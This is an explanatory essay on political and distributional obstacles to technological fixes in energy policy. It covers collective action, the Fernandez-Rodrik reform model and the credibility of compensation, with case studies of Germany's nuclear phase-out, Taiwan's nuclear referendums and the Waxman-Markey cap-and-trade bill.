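# Political and distributional obstacles to technological solutions: cases from energy and climate policy

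## Technological fixes and why a working one may not be adopted

A technological fix uses technology to reduce a social problem without first changing people's attitudes or behavior. Nuclear reactors, heat pumps, wind farms and machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air are all at least partly technological fixes, because they are meant to lower emissions while people light and heat their homes much as before. Many of these devices work, but governments have still delayed or abandoned some of them, and voters have punished parties over others. Germany's law to replace gas and oil heating, for instance, set off a long political fight over a kind of heater that engineers understand well.

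Some people oppose a technology because they doubt that it works. Others dislike the proposed solution so much that they come to doubt the problem, which psychologists call solution aversion. But a person can accept that the problem is real and that the technology works, and still have a good reason to vote against adopting it. Often the reason is the measure's distributional effects, meaning how its gains and losses fall on different people, places, industries and countries.

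### Weinberg's question

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a nuclear research center in Tennessee, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. According to Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, he had to work hard to convince audiences, and himself, that the idea was sound. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) complained that "social engineering", his name for getting many people to behave differently through law, education or moral pressure, is slow and often fails. He argued that technological problems need far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, he wrote, mobilizing the Manhattan Project was a fairly simple task. He therefore asked how many social problems engineers could get around by turning them into technological ones.

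Southern California's water shortage was one of Weinberg's examples. A social engineer would persuade people to use less water, or to stay in the Middle West, where it was plentiful. An aqueduct would bring more, but only by taking it from somebody else. Weinberg proposed using very large nuclear reactors to desalt seawater. People could then keep their green lawns and swimming pools without taking river water from anyone upstream. He expected huge desalting plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years.

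Weinberg wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He also conceded to his critics that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action," and concluded that technology could buy time but would never replace social engineering.

Desalination changes who has to be persuaded. Households can keep their habits, but a legislature has to approve the funding, a utility has to charge somebody for the water, and a coastal community has to accept a reactor. The attraction was that fewer people have to decide, but each of them has more power to stop the project.

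### Three rules, and who pays

Some problems suit a technological fix better than others. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, and the Columbia University economist Richard Nelson tried to identify them in a 2008 essay for *Nature*, "Three Rules for Technological Fixes." They compared vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have long worked on both, but vaccination has made great progress while no method of teaching reading has won lasting and widespread acceptance, according to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*.

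Hill gives the rules in *Three rules for technological fixes*. The first is that the technology must largely embody the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. A vaccine does this, which is why vaccination succeeds in the United States despite what Sarewitz and Nelson called a notoriously dysfunctional health system, whereas the success of a reading method depends on the teacher and the school. The second rule is that the effects must be assessable by relatively clear and uncontroversial criteria, so that doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can all act on the same evidence. The third is that research contributes most when it improves an existing standardized technical core, which vaccine makers have had for more than two centuries.

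Applying the rules to climate change, Sarewitz and Nelson favored research on air capture (removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere) over research on low-carbon energy. A capture plant removes carbon directly, regardless of what people drive or burn, and its operators can measure how much it collects.

All of this concerns whether a fix will work and whether people will be able to tell, not who pays for it. Sarewitz did think that technologies meeting the rules are better at overcoming political obstacles, and vaccines give that claim some support, since people have opposed them on moral and practical grounds from the start without stopping their long-term advance. But a vaccinated child gets a large share of the benefit, while whoever pays to remove a ton of carbon dioxide gets a tiny share, because everyone on Earth shares the atmosphere. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, published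 in Issues in Science and Technology, put the eventual cost of subsidizing enough clean technology for deep cuts in American emissions at hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

A power source could satisfy all three rules and still hurt people whose living depends on the old technology, for example by leaving a mining town without its main employer. Johnston (2018), writing for engineers in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, urged designers to consider the people who do not benefit from a fix as well as the customers and funders who do. This is sensible advice for designers, but it does not address what the people who do not benefit will do when they have a vote.

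### A net gain and a gain for everybody

When economists call a measure beneficial, they can mean either that its total gains exceed its total losses or that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose a measure gives ten people 5 each and leaves five others worse off by 4 each. The gains come to 50 and the losses to 20, so the group as a whole is ahead by 30, and the measure is beneficial in the first sense but not the second. A measure that is beneficial in the second sense is called a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, and very few large policies meet that standard.

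If the winners handed over 20 of their 50, the losers would break even and the winners would still have 30 among them. Such a transfer is a form of compensation, which means money, jobs or services given to those who lose from a measure. Jain and Majumdar (2020), in *State Capacity, Redistributive Compensation and the Political Economy of Economic Policy Reform*, point out that many reforms that could leave everybody better off do not pass, although they should if governments can compensate losers out of the winners' gains. Part of their explanation is that many governments have trouble finding the winners and taxing them. A government must also be willing to compensate the losers, which depends on who is pressing it.

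### Why the few often outorganize the many

A rule that would cost ten firms $1 million each and save ten million households $2 each would produce a net gain of $10 million. Any one of the firms would willingly pay a lobbyist to block the rule, but hardly any household would spend an afternoon defending $2. This pattern, in which a few people lose a lot while many people each gain a little, is called concentrated costs and diffuse benefits.

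The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of why large groups so often fail to act together in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Scholars had commonly assumed that people with a common interest would join forces to pursue it. Olson argued that people in a large group generally will not, unless somebody forces them or offers them something extra. Elinor Ostrom recalled that this claim soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis."

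A farmer who wants a tariff on imported grain will get the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the farm lobby, and his dues alone will almost certainly not determine whether the tariff passes, so he keeps his money. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, explains that in a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, and in a group of a million, a millionth. Two or three large firms, by contrast, each gain enough to act alone, and each notices what the others do, so they can bargain.

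Large groups do sometimes organize, which Olson attributed to "selective incentives," rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of the job. American farm organizations have deducted dues from the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives. Medical associations offer members journals, referrals and insurance. Established groups have more of these incentives than poor or scattered ones, and Olson could find no major country where most consumers belonged to an organization that worked mainly for consumers.

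In energy policy, coal companies and miners' unions already have offices, staff and funding, while the people who would benefit from a slightly cooler climate are not organized, and many of them are not yet born.

This argument calls for some caution, though. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* points out that Olson mainly asked how interest groups form at all, which is a different question from whether the few exploit the many, as the familiar slogan has it. Firms with a lot at stake have a free-rider problem too. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) also objected, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, that larger groups often produce larger movements. A student demonstration needs a minimum number of determined students, and a large university is more likely to have them. Women and Black Americans have built far larger movements in the United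 States than Armenian Americans have. Larger groups have more money and more potential enthusiasts, even if most members do nothing.

Olson's argument is a good guide to who will attend a hearing on an obscure rule, but a weaker guide to mass politics. It also cannot explain every failed reform, because the opponents, such as drivers or homeowners, are sometimes the majority.

### A reform that would help 60 people and loses 60 to 40

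*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows how a beneficial reform can fail even without a lobby opposing it. Voters in the model are rational and risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average payoff. Everyone knows how many people will win and how many will lose, but some voters do not know which group they will be in.

Take 100 voters. Forty know that the reform will bring them a gain of 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will also gain 1 and 40 will lose 0.8, but none of the 60 knows which. (The proportions are those of Fernandez and Rodrik's own example, with different payoffs.)

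| Voters | Number | Do they know their result before the vote? | Result for each, no repayment | Result for each if winners repay losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure winners | 40 | Yes | +1 | +0.467 |
| Unsure, will win | 20 | No | +1 | +0.467 |
| Unsure, will lose | 40 | No | −0.8 | 0 |

Without repayment, 60 people gain a total of 60 and 40 people lose a total of 32, for a net gain of 28. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass 60 to 40.

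Each unsure voter has a one in three chance of gaining 1 and a two in three chance of losing 0.8, so the average payoff is (20 × 1 − 40 × 0.8) ÷ 60, or −0.2. All 60 therefore vote no, and the reform fails 60 to 40. Because it isn't adopted, the 20 unsure voters who would have gained from it never learn that they would have.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's opposite case, 10 voters in 100 know they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each therefore expects to gain about 0.015 on average, and the reform passes unanimously. Once people learn their results, the 70 losers can repeal it. Over time, uncertainty favors the status quo, because voters can repeal a reform after seeing its effects but never see the effects of one they rejected.

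Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade reform. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened the economy against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's staunchest defender. Those histories fit the model but don't test it, since the businesses might have changed their minds for other reasons. Still, the setup applies well outside trade. A homeowner who hears of a new heating rule may know roughly what it will cost on average, but not what it will cost him until an installer has seen the house.

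A 2004 comment by the economist Ciccone, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, showed that the bias is less general than it seems. If all voters are equally uncertain, they approve exactly those reforms whose gains exceed their losses. In the example of the 100 voters, if nobody had known how the reform would affect them, each would have expected a gain of 0.28 and it would have passed 100 to 0. It fails only because 40 people already know they will gain, while the other 60 expect to lose on average. Ciccone also found that in Fernandez and Rodrik's trade model, some workers who would have rejected the reform had they known their costs support it once they have paid to change industries, because only the benefit is still to come. Uncertainty is therefore an obstacle under particular conditions, chiefly when the sure winners are too few to carry the vote and everyone else expects a loss on average.

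### The promise to repay

The obvious remedy is to promise the losers full compensation. This costs 40 × 0.8, or 32. Split equally among the 60 winners, that is about 0.533 each, so every winner keeps about 0.467 and every loser ends at zero. An unsure voter who trusts the promise has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.467 and otherwise breaks even, for an average gain of about 0.156, so this voter should vote yes, as should everyone else.

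But suppose the voter thinks the winners might not pay. Call the chance that they keep the promise *p*. The average payoff is then

0.156 × *p* − 0.2 × (1 − *p*),

and this is above zero only when *p* is greater than 0.2 ÷ 0.356. With exact fractions, that is 9/16, or 56.25%. A voter who thinks the promise is as likely to hold as not will still vote against a reform that, with the repayment, would hurt nobody.

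There is a decent reason to doubt that the payments would last. Once the reform is in force, everyone knows who won. The 60 winners outnumber the 40 losers, and each winner can save 0.533 by voting to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik called such schemes potentially "time-inconsistent" because the winners' best plan before the vote is no longer their best plan after it. Unsure voters can foresee this, so they need a credible promise, one that people expect to hold even after the government changes or the measure is in force.

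Econoclasm's *Political Economy of Reform* (2008), a blog survey of this literature, reports a 2003 result by Jain and Mukand that a later vote on compensation can rescue some reforms that raise total welfare, but not those that benefit a majority. The arithmetic above suggests that this is because losers can vote themselves a payment, without having to trust anyone, only if they end up as the majority, like the 70 disappointed voters. If only 40 in 100 lose, they depend on the goodwill of the other 60, so the losers' position weakens as a reform helps more people.

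In practice, a majority may compensate the losers because it thinks that is fair, because a court orders it to, or because it will need their votes on something else. The example leaves out these reasons. A government can also pay the losers before they bear the loss, or it can try to show that it is serious. Rodrik (1989), in *Promises, Promises*, considered a public that cannot distinguish a sincere reformer from a government that feigns interest in reform to get foreign aid, and concluded that the speed at which a government introduces reforms may reveal which kind it is. Such a signal helps with doubts about the current government's intentions, but less with doubts about the next government's.

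### Political will without the circle

When a measure fails, someone usually blames a lack of political will, but often the only evidence for that lack is the failure itself. Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, quote an earlier writer's complaint that the concept is "never defined except by its absence."

A usable definition of political will has to separate it from success, since either can occur without the other. Political will can mean decision-makers' readiness to accept political damage in order to adopt a measure. By this definition, a minister who stakes a career on a bill and then loses in court had plenty of political will, while a parliament that passes a popular subsidy by a huge margin may have needed none. Observers can also look for political will before the outcome is known, by checking whether leaders put money in the budget, include penalties that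 will annoy some people, or make public commitments that would be embarrassing to drop. Post and colleagues list several such signs.

Post and colleagues' own definition is wider. It requires a sufficient set of decision makers who share an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda and are committed to supporting a solution they all see as potentially effective. "Sufficient" means enough for success, so the definition is still slightly circular, even though they insist that will is an intention and separate from action. *Understanding 'Political Will'*, a paper on development policy, defines the term much more narrowly, as the determination of an individual political actor. That seems the better starting point, because it separates what a leader is willing to do from what the leader has the power to do.

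Property tax reform in two towns in Sierra Leone shows that local leaders' willingness to act can make a difference. *Understanding change as politics not political will* (Pedley, 2024), a British government note for aid workers, draws on a study of the reform. The tax promised small benefits to a large, uncoordinated group of citizens and threatened property owners, who were organized and often powerful. In Makeni, collection stalled because the council would not challenge those owners or give up chances for patronage. In Bo, the mayor and chief administrator led the effort in person. The council set clear rules for assessing property, held forums where taxpayers could object, and discussed its revenue and spending on the radio every week. An observer could have recorded all of these actions without waiting for the revenue figures. They probably also made the council's promises easier to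 believe.

### Elites, consensus and two technical terms

Elites are people with unusual power over a decision, such as legislators, ministers, senior officials, party leaders and heads of large firms. Political scientists call some of them "veto players," meaning that a policy cannot change unless they agree to the change or are at least indifferent to it. The head of a firm has no formal veto but can threaten to close a plant.

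Consensus as agreement means that most people in a group hold the same view, for example that the climate is warming or that a country should use less coal. This sense of the word doesn't cover how the group makes decisions.

Under a consensus voting rule, a proposal passes only if nobody, or almost nobody, objects. Olson's dictionary entry traces one version to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who recommended in 1896 that governments normally spend money only in ways that could win nearly unanimous support, given a suitable division of the taxes. Such a rule protects the 40 losers in the example above, but it also lets a few holdouts block a measure that nearly everyone wants.

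A carbon price is a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide emitted. With a carbon tax, the government sets the charge and emissions adjust to it. With permit trading, the government limits the number of permits, and firms set the price by buying and selling them.

Difference-in-differences estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If a governing party's vote falls by 6 points in towns with a new wind farm and by 2 points in similar towns without one, the estimated effect of the wind farm is a loss of 4 points. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the wind farms, the vote would have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns.

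## Nuclear power in Germany and Taiwan

Nuclear reactors, Alvin Weinberg's favorite technological fix, do some of what he hoped. They supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, emit almost no carbon dioxide or soot while running, and work on still nights, when wind turbines and solar panels don't. Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010 but closed its last reactor in April 2023. Taiwan closed its last in May 2025.

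Opponents object to the risk of a catastrophic accident, to waste that stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and to the cost and construction time of new reactors. France, for example, started building its Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007, planned to open it in 2012, and connected it to the grid in December 2024 at roughly four times the original budget. *Statement by Federal Environment Minister Carsten Schneider on nuclear power* (2026) argues that a large building program in Germany would use up money needed elsewhere, and that small reactors "have been on the horizon for decades" without becoming a realistic option.

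But that is an argument against building new reactors, whereas Germany and Taiwan closed existing ones. Waste is only a partial reason to close a reactor early, because both places must store decades' worth of it anyway. The case for closing a working reactor therefore depends mostly on the danger of an accident.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

A nuclear accident can be terrifying and still kill fewer people than coal plants do in normal operation. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020, updated 2024) compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

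| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The death rates for nuclear, wind and solar are too close to rank. The hydropower rate comes almost entirely from one dam failure in China in 1975, which killed about 171,000 people. For coal, oil and gas, Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) relies on a 2007 study of European plants, which have good pollution controls. Newer research on air pollution suggests that the worldwide rate for coal could be from 93 to 224.

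The nuclear rate assumes 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths were caused by the strain of evacuation rather than by radiation. The World Health Organization suggested in 2005 that Chernobyl's toll could reach 4,000, and other reports from those years gave estimates from 16,000 to 60,000. These higher estimates assumed that even very low doses of radiation cause some cancers, but a United Nations scientific committee has since concluded that the general public's exposure was too low to have this effect. Even with 60,000 Chernobyl deaths, the nuclear rate would be about 0.7, which is much higher than the rate for wind but less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

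### From the first protests to the last reactor

Germans were protesting at reactor sites by the 1970s, and the antinuclear movement helped create the Green Party. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as junior partner to the Social Democrats (SPD). That government banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by about 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's center-right coalition pushed the last closure back into the 2030s.

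A tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on March 11, 2011. Within days, Merkel suspended the extensions to German reactor lifetimes and took eight older reactors offline, and they never reopened. By May the government had decided to close all seventeen reactors by 2022. They were no more dangerous than they had been the previous autumn, but the politics had changed. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2019) reports that some 250,000 people had joined protests. Merkel's party had just lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost sixty years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

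In 2011, party leaders gave way to the public. The closures stayed popular for years, and in a 2015 survey more than 81% of German residents supported them. Opinion had turned by the time the last reactors closed, after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine cut Germany's gas supply and raised prices. Within the governing coalition, the Free Democrats wanted to keep the three remaining reactors for longer and the Greens wanted them closed. Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD settled the dispute by letting them run until mid-April 2023. A poll for the broadcaster ARD that month found that 59% of Germans thought the exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right. By then the three plants supplied about 5% of the country's electricity, according to Zimová (2026), in *German chancellor*.

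The most visible losers were the four large companies that owned the reactors. By Olson's reasoning, a handful of firms with billions at stake should have been hard to beat, and they did oppose the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest two reasons why they did not fight harder: the government would have let them run the reactors into the 2030s only if they paid a new tax on nuclear fuel, and they also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. The companies could also sue, and after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favor, the government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

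### What the closures cost everyone else

The cost of a closure depends on how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, which nobody can observe. Jarvis and colleagues first compared the year before March 15, 2011, with the year after it. Nuclear output fell by about 5 gigawatt-hours in an average hour, and hard coal output rose by 2 to 3.

That comparison becomes unreliable over a longer period. Coal prices fell sharply after 2011 while gas prices rose, so coal plants would have run more anyway. The comparison also can't show which coal plants ran more, which matters because a plant near a city harms more people than the same plant in open country.

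Jarvis and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records of individual plants. The model predicts how much electricity each plant will generate in a given hour from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants. It treats each cross-border grid connection as another plant, so imports count as production. On records held back from training, it explained 61% of the variation between hours and 93% of the variation in yearly averages.

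They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the ten closures that had happened by then and once as if those reactors had kept running at 80% of capacity. The other plants have less demand to meet in the second run. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

The closures removed an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. The working paper values the annual cost as follows, in 2017 dollars.

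| Effect of the closures | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less accident risk and waste | −0.2 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest item represents about 1,100 deaths a year, each valued at $7.9 million. The death rates above give a similar estimate. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, 28.5 terawatt-hours of coal power comes to about 700 deaths a year from hard coal alone.

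The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022), which has the same title, gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, compared with about €11 billion for the 2019 figure at that period's exchange rate. Air pollution still accounts for most of the cost, and coal and imports still replace most of the lost power.

A wide range seems right, because the working paper's checks change the total substantially. Valuing a life at $3 million, one of the lowest German figures Jarvis and colleagues had seen, cuts the total to $6.4 billion. A separate estimate from air pollution monitor readings gives roughly 540 deaths a year and puts their cost at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. Jarvis and colleagues call the two results "remarkably consistent," although they differ by a factor of two. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out,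 Atomausstieg*, attribute 5,800 deaths to the closure of all seventeen reactors since 2011. That averages fewer than 500 a year up to 2023, which is closer to the lower estimate.

### Doubts about the Germany that kept its reactors

The estimate assumes that if Germany had kept its reactors, it would otherwise have been much the same. There are several reasons to doubt this, and the most important concerns renewable energy. David Roberts, a writer at the environmental magazine Grist, argued that Germany could never have built an all-renewable grid if it had kept its cheap nuclear power. If he is right, some of the new wind and solar power should be counted as a benefit of the phase-out.

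Jarvis and colleagues tested a version of Roberts's claim. After the 2011 decision, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%, or by roughly 30 terawatt-hours a year. Crediting the phase-out with a steady build-up to that amount lowers its annual cost from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. The test can't rule out Roberts's claim, which covers more than a change in a target. But new renewables would have fully made up for the closures only if the phase-out had caused about 53 extra terawatt-hours a year from the start.

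The researchers also trained the model on plant behavior from 2015 to 2017, the only years with hourly records for individual plants, when most of the closures it studies had already happened. They then used it to predict how a grid with many more reactors would run, and could not calculate standard errors for those predictions. The $1.8 billion estimate for climate damage is also open to question, because European power plants trade a limited number of emission permits, so extra emissions in Germany can mean fewer elsewhere. This objection doesn't apply to air pollution, which harms the people who live downwind.

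The $12.2 billion also excludes investment costs. Keeping the reactors open would have required about $10 billion of work on them, while closing them created a need for new coal or gas plants. The phase-out's net effect on investment could have ranged from a one-time saving of $2 billion to a one-time cost of $18 billion.

All of these doubts affect the size of the estimated cost, but only the strongest form of Roberts's argument seems able to turn that cost into a gain.

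### How likely would an accident have to be?

The closures would pay for themselves only if Germany otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that each reactor would otherwise have run for ten more years, so the phase-out made a difference from 2011 to 2032. Over those 21 years it would cost about $250 billion. The highest estimates of Fukushima's cost to Japan are around $750 billion.

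One study estimates a 50% chance of another Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so if they were of average safety, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was between about 0.4% and 1%. At the low published estimate of the phase-out's cost, €3 billion a year, the chance needed to break even drops to around 10%, still about ten times the top of that range.

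A German accident could have been worse than Fukushima, where the wind carried much of the fallout over the Pacific. But if the chance of an accident was 1%, one would have to cost $25 trillion, more than five times Germany's annual GDP, to justify a cost of $250 billion. People reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy fire insurance, but rarely so much more. The published paper concludes that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate either the risk or the cost of an accident.

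Many people probably overestimated the danger of nuclear power. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have found since the 1970s that people judge a danger partly by how dreadful and uncontrollable it seems, and that they tend to overestimate the risk of nuclear accidents. Deaths from coal smoke are also harder to trace than a reactor accident, since no family can know that its relative was one of the 1,100 people killed by the extra smoke that year. People also fear being forced from their homes, as more than 100,000 were around Fukushima, and a count of deaths mostly leaves out that harm.

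The financial cost was just as hard to notice. The phase-out raised wholesale electricity prices by an estimated 3.9%, but other factors brought them down from about $71 to $42 per megawatt-hour between 2010 and 2017, so consumers saw only a smaller fall than they would have otherwise. In Fernandez and Rodrik's voting example, people who fear a loss vote no, but most of the people who lost money from the phase-out never found out that they had.

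Solution aversion doesn't explain the German case well. Germans disliked one solution to climate change, nuclear power, but didn't come to doubt the problem, and they broadly supported a shift to renewable energy that cost €26 billion in 2017 alone.

### German policy in late 2026

Many of Germany's leaders now regret the nuclear exit but refuse to reverse it. Friedrich Merz, the conservative chancellor since May 2025, called it a "major strategic mistake" in January 2026. Two months later he said he regretted the decision but called it irreversible, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout* notes that his party, the CDU, had proposed only to examine whether the most recently closed reactors could be reactivated. Its coalition partner, the SPD, kept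 even that proposal out of the coalition agreement. A majority for a restart would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), with which the CDU refuses to govern, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026). The SPD is therefore a veto player, although public opinion has moved away from its position.

Operators have also removed the fuel from the reactors and begun dismantling the plants, so a restart would mean rebuilding large sections of them, as Brussels Signal (2026) reported. Former plant managers nevertheless wrote to Merz in June that a restart was feasible, citing a report by a consultancy and a pro-nuclear group which found that up to 14 reactors could run again. But in the letter, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), they conceded that the operators have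 no interest in restarting the reactors under current rules.

Katherina Reiche, the economy and energy minister, had explained the reluctance a year earlier, saying that companies would need to trust the decision "not just for one legislative period, but beyond" (Amelang and Wehrmann, 2025, *Germany's new energy minister rules out return to conventional nuclear*). Investors, like voters, need a credible promise, because a company that rebuilt a reactor would have to run it for many years to earn its money back. Germany reversed its nuclear policy twice between 2010 and 2011.

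Small reactors aren't a quick solution, since experts in Reiche's own ministry consider them not yet ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). In November Reiche planned to temporarily bring coal and oil plants back from the reserve, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026). After conservative parties that favor nuclear power won Spain's election at the end of that month, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the big open question for nuclear power in Europe.

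### Taiwan's referendums

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) won power in 2016 promising a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025. It wrote that deadline into law and planned to close the island's six reactors as their 40-year licenses ran out, relying on imported gas for half of the island's electricity. In December 2021, voters rejected a proposal to start up the unfinished Lungmen plant. Three other votes since 2016 have concerned the phase-out itself or the restart of a closed plant.

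| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No | Yes votes as a share of eligible voters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Repeal the 2025 deadline | 5.9 million | 4.0 million | 30% | Passed |
| August 2025 | Restart the Maanshan plant if regulators find it safe | 4.3 million | 1.5 million | 22% | Failed |
| November 28, 2026 | End the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 7,434,677 | 4,557,768 | 37% | Passed |

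The 2018 vote removed the deadline from the law, but two months later the economics minister announced that no plant would get an extension or restart, citing "strong public objection." The licenses continued to expire. In May 2025 the legislature, where the opposition had a majority, voted to allow reactors to run for 60 years, but Maanshan's last reactor closed days later.

To pass, a proposal needs more yes votes than no votes, and the yes votes must equal at least a quarter of all eligible voters, which was 5,000,959 people in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The rule prevents a small, keen group from deciding the outcome when turnout is low. It also means that a proposal can fail with a larger share of the vote than one that passes. In August 2025, 74% of valid votes were yes, but the proposal fell about 660,000 votes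 short of the threshold. In November 2026, only 62% were yes, and it passed easily.

The main difference was probably the date. The 2018 and 2026 referendums were held alongside local elections, so people who came to vote for a mayor also received a ballot on nuclear power. There was no island-wide election in August 2025. The 2026 referendum drew about 3.1 million more yes votes and about 3.0 million more no votes than the 2025 one. The questions differed and some people may have changed their minds, but the figures suggest that the extra voters split almost evenly and that their yes votes still carried the proposal over the threshold.

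The timing may also have helped the politicians. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, told the Associated Press that the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), wanted to use the issue to turn out its supporters for the local elections. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) reports that he barely saw nuclear power mentioned in the campaign. The result is therefore weaker evidence that voters thought the issue through and changed their minds than the margin of almost 2.9 million votes suggests.

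The KMT and its ally, the Taiwan People's Party, argued that nuclear power would steady the electricity supply, keep prices affordable and serve the chip and artificial intelligence industries, which use a lot of electricity. Nuclear power would also reduce the island's dependence on imported gas. The wording of the question was not neutral, since it referred to using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy." The DPP government prefers to build renewable energy faster, and it has to consider safety and waste on a crowded island with frequent earthquakes. President Lai Ching-te has nevertheless been more open to nuclear power than his predecessor and has said he would not rule it out.

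The 2026 vote gives the government a mandate to reconsider, but it does not by itself restart any reactor or repeal any law. Taiwan has an advantage over Germany because its state-owned power company is refurbishing the Maanshan plant and submitted a restart plan to the nuclear regulator in March 2026. The plant could be running again in about two years. The cabinet accepted the result and repeated its three conditions for any restart: assured safety, a solution for the waste and "social consensus." Engineers and regulators can test safety, but consensus is harder to judge, since 37% of eligible voters said yes, 23% said no and 40% did not cast a valid vote.

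## Limits on carbon emissions in the United States Congress

The United States has never put a national price on carbon dioxide. It came closest in late June 2009, when the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts. The Senate never voted on it. The bill's backers had to persuade elites, mainly members of Congress and the heads of companies that those members listened to, rather than win a referendum, as was necessary in Taiwan.

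### How the bill shared out the permits

Waxman-Markey would have cut emissions from the sources it covered to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. Companies would have needed a permit for every ton they emitted. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* explains that they could have traded these permits with one another. Trading leads companies to make the cheapest cuts first. If a permit costs $20, a power company that can avoid a ton for $5 will do so, while a cement maker that would have to spend $60 will buy a permit instead.

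This is the main reason economists favor carbon pricing. The University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* notes that they still consider it the most efficient way to reduce emissions. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed a statement, published in The Wall Street Journal in January 2019, calling for a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to Americans in equal payments. Permit trading leads to the cheapest cuts regardless of who initially gets the permits, but members of Congress cared a great deal about who got them.

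A government can auction permits or give them away. Free permits compensate companies while leaving them a reason to cut emissions. If permits are $20 per ton, a power company that emits 100 tons has to pay $2,000 for them, or $400 if it gets 80 free. In both cases it saves $20 for each ton it cuts, because it needs one fewer permit.

In the program's early years, the government would have given away about 85% of the permits. The electricity sector would have received the largest share, more than a third. Most of that would have gone to local utilities, which would have had to use it for their customers' benefit. The formula counted past emissions as well as sales, which helped regions that burned coal. Gas utilities, refineries, carmakers and manufacturers with foreign competitors would also have received some permits. Most of the revenue from auctioning the rest would have gone to low-income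 households.

Much of this bargaining began outside Congress, in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of corporate executives and leaders of large environmental groups. USCAP started in 2007 and published a detailed plan in January 2009. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap-and-trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), its strategy was to work with businesses that would then bring in Republican votes. It needed those votes because Democrats from states that produced or burned a lot of coal were going to vote no.

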